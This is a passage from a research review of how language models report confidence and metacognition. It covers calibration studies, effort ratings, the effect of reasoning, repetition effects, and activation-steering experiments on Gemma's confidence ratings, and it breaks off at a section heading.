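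In an early study from 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems as a category or a percentage, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two later studies. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but that they were still overconfident when simply asked for a number. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of asking for confidence and found that calibration was poor across them.

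Models tend to report high, round confidence figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. In Cacioli's tests, the small model Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its trivia answers and got 57.2% of them right. Because nearly every answer had the same score, most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer were ties, which kept AUROC close to 0.5, at 0.554.

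### Ratings of effort and ability

If models almost always state high confidence, asking them to rate something else may be more useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether their twelve models' ratings of effort, ability, understanding and other qualities predicted errors on 38 tasks in eight domains. They counted a low effort rating as a prediction of success.

For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did. On standard tasks, the AUROC of each model's best rating was higher than that of confidence by an average of 10.1 points in proprietary models and 8.4 points in open-source ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals added little.

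These gains are somewhat flattering, because confidence was one of the seven ratings and the best of seven cannot do worse than one of its members. Using effort for every model and task gives a much smaller advantage. Across 17 overlapping categories of task, the average AUROC was 0.682 for effort and 0.664 for confidence. The average hides large differences in both directions:

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
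|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Fast, intuitive judgment | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Knowledge of procedures | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
| Cause and effect | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |

Models' ratings of effort did best on reasoning tasks, while their ratings of ability and confidence did best on recall. Research on people would suggest almost the reverse, since the best evidence that ease guides human confidence comes from studies of fact recall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that a model's effort has no inherent connection with whether it retrieves a fact correctly. That fits the fact that an ordinary transformer uses a fixed amount of computation per token.

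Asking about effort can also change what a model does. In another experiment, models could decline to answer hard questions, and in some conditions they first had to reflect on a quality such as confidence or effort. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 32.2% of the questions it attempted when it had no instruction to reflect, 35.2% when it reflected on its confidence, and 39.4% when it reflected on effort. Its accuracy may have risen only because it declined more of the doubtful questions. Reflecting on effort made almost no difference to Gemini 3.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

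Difficulty ratings were less useful in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam. The models rated the hardest problems as hard, but on the other problems their ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The models were overconfident overall, with average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%, but most were underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages, and overconfident on hard logic problems. The researchers preregistered the study but made the comparison between easy and hard tests only afterwards.

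The researchers also designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies, because tests on different subjects differ in other ways too. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For a range of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

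The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, so it does not require a special bias about hard questions. For example, if a model's confidence is always 40% plus half its accuracy, it will report 85% confidence on a test where it gets 90% right, and 55% on a test where it gets 30% right.

Michael and colleagues measured this insensitivity by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the chance of success did, and a slope of 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, it was 0.996.

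However, difficulty on LifeEval has little to do with how easily a model produces its answer. A guess of 82 is not necessarily harder to generate when it has to be right within one year than within twenty. The model has to work out from the prompt that the one-year task is harder, and the reasoning models were apparently much better at this.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. Both kinds were built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They prompted every model to reason towards an answer, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of the ten categories. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration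 and discrimination.

Higher accuracy does not explain the whole improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% vs. 64%), but it had a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643) and a lower calibration error. In other pairs, the gain was mostly in calibration. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had a much lower calibration error than the ordinary version (0.042 vs. 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 vs. 0.769).

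The three exceptions all came from multiple-choice tests. When an ordinary model worked out an answer that was not among the options, it tended to pick the closest option and lower its confidence from 95% to 85%. The missing option was a sign that something was wrong, and an open-ended question would not provide that sign.

To test whether the reasoning caused the improvement, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the models' traces at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In reasoning models, but not in ordinary ones, calibration improved steadily as the trace continued. Removing passages in which a model explored alternatives or revised its reasoning made calibration worse. Prompting a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped only a little. So considering other answers seems to matter more than reflecting on how sure one is, as it did when people wrote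 down reasons against their own answers.

Qwen3 can answer with reasoning on or off, so comparing the two modes would have been especially informative. But the paper's tables give identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on and a different model, QwQ, on every measure and every set of questions. One model's figures are probably a copying error, so the size of Qwen3's improvement from turning reasoning on is uncertain.

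Lacombe and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion after varying how many tokens a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could use to reason. They asked it to predict the confidence level (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had assigned to each of 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. In a similar test on whether substances cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

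In this study, "overconfidence" meant overestimating scientists' certainty. For example, the model counted as overconfident if it predicted "high" when scientists had medium confidence in a statement. The model did not say how sure it was of its predictions, so it could have overestimated scientists' certainty while being quite unsure of its own answers.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, the early rise could be due to chance. Letting a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search online raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, which Lacombe and colleagues take as evidence that models need information more than reasoning. But the labels appear in the published reports, so the model may have looked up some of the answers.

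The two studies can both be right, because one compares how sure differently trained models are of their own answers, while the other varies one model's reasoning budget and tests its judgements of other people's certainty. A direct test would vary a single model's budget and record its confidence in its own answers. The experiments with interrupted traces come closest, and their results favour more reasoning, at least up to the length at which the models stopped on their own.

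### Whose difficulty a model reports

A question can be hard for people, for language models in general or for one model in particular. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes human difficulty from a model's expected success rate, which is the probability that an answer sampled from that model is correct. Researchers estimate human difficulty from people's results, much as chess ratings are estimated from games. If a model's reports of difficulty reflect how hard questions are for that model in particular, they should predict its own errors better than another model's.

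Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a model could rate its effort accurately just by recognising that similar questions are usually easy or hard. Their results give some support to this explanation. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1, the twelve models' agreement about which tasks took more effort was 0.83 for standard tasks and 0.81 for hard ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for confidence. On standard tasks, effort ratings also correlated more with the length of the question (0.29) than with the length of the model's response (0.14). If the models were reporting how much work they had done, their ratings would probably correlate more with response length than with question length.

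Other results suggest that the ratings also depend on the model. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and effort still helped to predict errors after the researchers controlled for question and response length. Most of the predictive value of effort, ability and understanding also remained after they controlled for outside ratings of each question's difficulty, though those ratings came from a single language model. But a large model could report less effort on everything because it has learned that it is capable, which would not help to identify the questions it finds hard.

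Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this more directly with 20 models and six benchmarks. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge its own abilities without trying the task, beyond what a signal shared by all models would explain. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer, yes or no. On factual questions, the models seemed to rank difficulty in much the same order and to differ mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

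The researchers then compared pairs of models. If models can judge their own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should succeed more often than one that says it can't. They measured this with a correlation that would be 1 if differences in confidence always matched differences in performance. It was 0.037 on a set of factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and even these small correlations disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy. A gap in overall accuracy can produce a positive correlation because a strong model that says yes to every question will outperform a weak model that says no to every question, even though neither distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

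The shared ranking was not very accurate either. On the factual questions, the difficulty implied by the models' yes and no answers correlated at 0.59 with the difficulty implied by their results. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed or performed alike.

The one apparent exception was a mathematics benchmark, where a correlation of 0.072 persisted between models of equal accuracy. This correlation came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they want to measure self-knowledge that does not depend on an attempt. But in Koriat's account of human memory, people also judge whether they know an answer by starting to search for it, so an attempt is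 a reasonable basis for a feeling of knowing.

The study has limited bearing on fluency because it asks for a yes-or-no judgment before the model answers. At that point, the model cannot report how hard the answer was to produce, and a yes or no loses any finer differences in confidence. The method could miss a signal that arises while the model generates its answer.

Moran and Whiting also found that the average judgment of all the models usually predicted a given model's accuracy better than its own judgment did, even when they asked it 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own judgment. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of pairs, because averaging over many models cancels out their individual mistakes. The average could predict better even if each model's judgment contained information about itself that the other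 models' judgments lacked.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) avoided this problem in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking the same model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general". They studied nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. When models saw the exact test items, their behaviour correlated at 0.24 with their predictions about themselves and at 0.28 with their predictions about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering.

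One of the nine tests measured how many questions a model answered correctly in each subject. Only about 4% of the reliable variation on this test was specific to one model, because the models largely found the same subjects hard. A model that knew only which subjects are hard for AI could therefore predict its scores nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge of itself. Shared difficulty is thus a useful warning for users, but a test across broad subjects can hardly detect self-knowledge, so researchers need questions on which models differ.

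### Training models to predict their accuracy

Models can learn to state confidence that reflects how difficult an answer was for them to generate. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to do this. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then trained the model to state its usual accuracy at that level of agreement as its confidence. After training, a model could state its confidence after generating one answer instead of several.

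On new questions from the datasets used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on expert multiple-choice questions, from 0.53 to 0.76 on grade-school arithmetic and from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia. Its accuracy hardly changed, so better answers cannot explain the gains. On medical questions, legal questions and TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06. Calibration error on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18, plausibly because the training taught the model to trust answers on which its samples agree.

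Steyvers and colleagues found that models trained to give better percentages for their confidence did not get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on the choice did not improve the percentages either. The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of drawing on one sense of uncertainty. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together improved its performance on both.

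The choice of training examples also matters. In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence about everything, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

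Cacioli then restored the discarded questions, which was not part of the original plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained on the same confidence figures in shuffled order stayed at chance. But the successful model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that was not in the training data, its AUROC was only 0.616.

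Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The predictions came from an added readout of the models' internal values, not from words. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics.

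The researchers compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probability is on one option. It is the entropy score that Gabriel and Wang used for first tokens, but computed over the answer options.

If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the three other options 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. The model should therefore give a low figure if it is predicting its accuracy and a high one if it is reporting how easily it settles on an answer.

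The predictions followed accuracy more closely when the questions resembled the training data, and consistency more closely when they did not. For Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on new arithmetic questions similar to those in training. On medical topics absent from its training questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer would, but on unfamiliar kinds it relies on how concentrated its own answers are.

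This is some of the better evidence that a model can learn to report its own difficulty in generating an answer rather than just the question's difficulty. The evidence would be stronger if each model's predictions matched its own consistency better than they matched another model's, since different models may be consistent on the same questions. The signal also fails when a model is confidently wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

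## Experiments that change ease but not truth

Kelley and Lindsay made people more confident in a wrong answer by having them read it beforehand. A researcher can do much the same to a language model by adding text to its prompt or editing its reasoning trace, then measuring its confidence in an answer whose correctness hasn't changed. These changes can greatly raise the probability the model assigns to its answer. They affect its stated confidence less consistently, and agreement between samples usually remains informative.

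### Reasoning before answering

*Multiple Choice Questions* compared seven models on more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning first raised confidence in all seven models, especially in wrong answers.

The larger increase for wrong answers may partly be a ceiling effect, because the models already gave right answers higher probabilities and so had less room to raise them. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which would justify some extra confidence.

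A better comparison uses only the questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Its accuracy on these is the same in both conditions, so only its confidence can differ. Calibration error on these questions rose with reasoning in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell slightly, presumably because reasoning corrected some of its answers.

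Even unsound reasoning can raise a model's confidence. One model was asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms but still chose the right answer, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly.

### How a trace settles its own answer

Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so a trace usually settles the answer before the model writes it, as Althoubi argued. The probability of an answer before any reasoning is an average over all the traces the model could write:

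p(answer | question) = Σ p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces about Australia's capital conclude "Canberra" and 40% conclude "Sydney", and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the city its trace reached. The overall probability of Canberra is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but a single run will show 0.99 for one city or the other. The model's uncertainty is now in which trace it generates, so a researcher has to sample several traces to see it.

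*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. It scored each confidence measure with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of right and wrong answers and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics problems with pictures, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason was right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. But with reasoning, the ratio for the probability of the answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, while the ratio for agreement between ten samples rose from 0.35 to 0.77. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the ratio for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

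The model gave an answer a higher final probability the more often that answer had appeared in the trace, even among wrong answers. The model was less confident after longer traces, so length cannot explain the increase. However, a model might mention an answer more often because it has better reasons for it.

To find out whether the mentions themselves mattered, Welch and colleagues replaced every exact mention of the answer in a trace with a mask, kept the final answer the same, and recomputed its probability. They did this for 3,900 questions that require outside knowledge as well as an image:

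| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 |
| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Trace with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, although it could not make any answer more accurate. This is strong evidence that repeating an answer raises a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. The results were less clear for the mathematics problems, where masking random tokens also did a lot of damage, perhaps by removing steps of the calculation.

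### Repeating a false statement

The closest copy of the human experiments plants the wrong answer in the prompt. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and put a false statement before each one. Before asking who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, they stated that Alfred Hitchcock did. They repeated the statement up to ten times. The four models, now old, gave these shares of correct answers:

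| Model | No statement | Once | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 92.1% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 78.1% | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 51.6% | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.9% | 35.9% | 23.1% | 15.8% |

The first statement is testimony, so a model that accepts it may be relying on the user's word. The second copy adds no information, but it lowered accuracy by another 13 to 16 points in every model. As the number of copies grew, the models also gave higher probabilities to their wrong answers, while the probabilities of their right answers levelled off. Low token probability therefore became a less reliable sign of error as errors became more common.

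Unrelated statements reduced accuracy much less. A single one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.8% and Mistral-7B's to 86.6%, so extra text alone does not explain the larger drops.

Fastowski and Kasneci also tried explicitly asking for the true answer in the prompt. With ten copies of the false statement, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.7% to 81.0% but Llama-2-13B's only from 15.8% to 17.7%. This request was a weaker safeguard than the warning in Kelley and Lindsay's experiment because Fastowski and Kasneci did not tell the models that the statement might be false. A user who repeats a sentence ten times may also seem to insist on it, so the models could have been deferring to the user.

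Experiments on the illusory truth effect reduce this problem. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, and psychologists usually explain this by fluency. According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), a typical test uses statements that are neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as a claim that orchids once grew wild on every continent. In that paper's own test on an early OpenAI model, repetition raised the model's ratings of truth but not of importance, interest or sentiment.

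Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test with four small models and the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements:

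| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

If repetition raises every rating, the model may simply rate familiar things more highly, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect. Bouleimen and colleagues report this effect in Qwen and an illusory truth effect in Gemma, where truth ratings rose the most. But Gemma's sentiment ratings rose by 0.70, so much of the rise in its truth ratings could also come from a general effect of repetition. In GPT-5-nano, repetition had no reliable effect on truth ratings.

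The surrounding posts also accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the statements themselves (24%). The effect of repetition on truth ratings therefore differs greatly between models, and even in a susceptible model it may not carry over to another setting. The study did not measure whether repetition had made the statements more probable to the models, so it cannot link the higher ratings to ease.

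### A model's own earlier answers

A model's earlier answer can also influence its later one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice attributed to another language model, which the researchers had invented.

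Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Without any advice, it never changed an answer it was shown. Showing the answer also raised the probability the model gave it, although the answer added no new evidence about the city, since the same model had produced it from the same question.

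A model can give too much weight to both its own earlier answer and criticism of it. When the invented adviser disagreed, the models lowered their confidence by more than the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

Longer conversations give weaker evidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), researchers repeatedly asked a model, "Are you sure?" Once it had given several wrong answers, its next one was likely to be wrong too. The paper compares this to giving a model worked examples with incorrect labels, but a hard question would produce repeated errors even if the earlier answers had no effect on the later ones.

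Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, expected models to state higher confidence as they elaborated on their own answers over five turns. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 points, and GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. Each model answered only 15 questions, and confidence on the factual ones was already 98% to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

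### Competing associations

Familiarity can make a model less certain of a correct answer, as well as more certain of a wrong one. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson found that people take longer to recognise or reject a fact about a person or place if that person or place appears in many other facts. He called this the fan effect. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", in which each person and place appeared up to three times. They then asked whether a particular person was in a particular place, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to "present" and "absent".

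When a pair was not on the list, "absent" was always the correct answer, but two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave it a lower probability if the person appeared in more of the listed sentences. When the pair was on the list, the number of other sentences that mentioned the person had no reliable effect, perhaps because the models could find the exact sentence.

A second experiment used associations the models had learned in training. The models were given a list of a random half of the members of a category, such as birds, and had to judge whether another bird was on it. Mistral and SOLAR were less sure that a typical bird was absent than that an unusual one was, although the random selection made both equally likely to be listed. Four other models showed no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues excluded low-probability answers using cut-offs based on the results, and they caution that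 the effect may be too weak to cause errors.

Stronger associations can lead a model to the wrong answer even when it has learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, except for one detail that ruled one of them out. In their example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The mention of relativity may draw it to Einstein despite the "not".

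Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across four model families at two levels of reasoning. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding facts for 76% of the descriptions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell from 23.9% to 0.2%. Many of its errors therefore came from failing to use facts it could recall.

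More reasoning greatly reduced the error rates of some models, to 6.2% for Claude and from 37.2% to 10.6% for DeepSeek, although Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. So reasoning can stop a model from giving the first answer that comes up, even though it can also inflate the probability of whatever answer it reaches.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often each association appeared in training. In their mathematical model, the odds of the tempting answer depend on its frequency relative to the correct one:

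p(tempting) / p(correct) ≳ (training frequency of tempting association / training frequency of correct association) × (strength of tempting prediction / strength of correct prediction)

This version assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations, so it nearly assumes the error it is meant to explain. A more general version treats the prompt as evidence, so the model gives the tempting answer only if that answer's advantage from training outweighs the evidence from the prompt.

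The researchers could not measure the training frequencies, so they used a rough substitute. The results did not support the idea that the models simply prefer famous names, because all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers suggest that the associations causing errors are more specific, such as between a scientist and an award or institution.

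These errors are also hard to detect from generation difficulty. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, and two other uncertainty measures scored 0.552 and 0.580. The model produced the wrong name almost as consistently as the right one. Checking its answers against the profiles of both scientists raised the AUROC to 0.987, but this only works when the profiles are available.

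Models make similar errors about everyday decisions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions with the same kind of trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

The length of a reasoning trace can also change without any change in the problem. Braun and colleagues lengthened traces by inserting filler, but irrelevant text before a question shortens them. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The average trace of Qwen3.5-27B shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, so it would have been a mistake to treat the shorter traces as a sign of confidence.

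Shorter traces do not always reduce accuracy much. On graduate-level science questions, an unrelated question earlier in the conversation shortened Gemini 3 Flash's traces by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Much of what the models left out was checking. In Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare text shortened the part of the trace before the first candidate answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%.

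To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning traces and had the model continue them with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. With no Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time, and "Wait" appeared in 11% of the continuations. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, those figures were 46% and 5%.

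They also asked Qwen3-32B to state its confidence in the same unfinished solutions. The table shows how often it gave its highest rating:

| How the model had written the trace | No extra text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Shakespeare | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Each row uses the same solutions, so the Shakespeare text could not have made them more likely to be correct. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's stated confidence can rise for no good reason. It does not show that the solutions became easier for the model, because the researchers did not identify how the extra text affects it internally. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found a related pattern in token probabilities, which became more concentrated as the context grew longer, even where the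 model's prediction was wrong.

Telling a model to check its work only partly solves the problem. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma 4 31B's traces, its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt. It reached 71.8% when they also removed Shakespeare, close to the 72.7% it scored without any distraction.

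### Long explanations and their readers

Most users never see token probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from a broad multiple-choice test and a trivia set, and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

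| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Confidence was the probability of the chosen option for the first two models and p(true) for GPT-4o. All three models' probabilities contained information about correctness that their explanations mostly did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

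People may have treated a longer explanation as a sign of more evidence. Ease of reading is an unlikely reason, since a long explanation takes more effort to read. In the experiments on listing reasons, people had to work harder to produce a longer list. Someone who reads the list doesn't do that work, so she can't tell from her own effort that the last few reasons were hard to find.

Readers did respond to explicit doubt, and were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's own confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, they simulated this from existing ratings and did not test it on new participants. The method also needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a developer takes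 that score from the answer's token probability after a long reasoning trace, the wording could make readers more certain of the model's mistakes.

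## Interventions on the internal signals behind verbalized confidence

Irrelevant text in a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence, but experiments on prompts cannot show which internal signal produces that confidence. Some researchers have therefore measured and changed the model's internal activity. In the most detailed of these experiments, verbalized confidence depended only weakly on the answer's token probabilities and more on the model's evaluation of its finished answer. That evaluation may still be affected by kinds of ease that token probabilities don't measure.

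### An assessment made before the request

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activity, which every layer updates. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per token. The activity at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

Kumaran and colleagues used this one-way flow in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model computes its confidence. They had Gemma answer trivia questions, then showed it each question again with its own answer. The answer was followed by a line break and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. Activity at the line break could not depend on the request that came after it. If changing that activity changed the rating, Gemma must have assessed the answer before the request.

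One method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the model's activity at one token and layer. To make the pattern, the researchers took the average activity for 25 answers that Gemma had rated most confident and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated least confident. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern could not just represent the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

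Patching copies activity from a normal run into a damaged one. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced Gemma's confidence ratings to the lowest level. Restoring normal activity at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. In the opposite test, they left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activity with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

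The line break might have stored the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To check, the researchers swapped the model's activity there between questions. Activity from a low-rated answer lowered the confidence rating of a high-rated answer more than activity from another high-rated answer did. The reverse swap raised ratings. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the transferred activity must have carried some information about confidence.

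Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token uses information from another. Blocking the last prompt token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. In a shorter version of the prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. Gemma therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it gives a rating. In the original prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

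### How much of the rating is token probability

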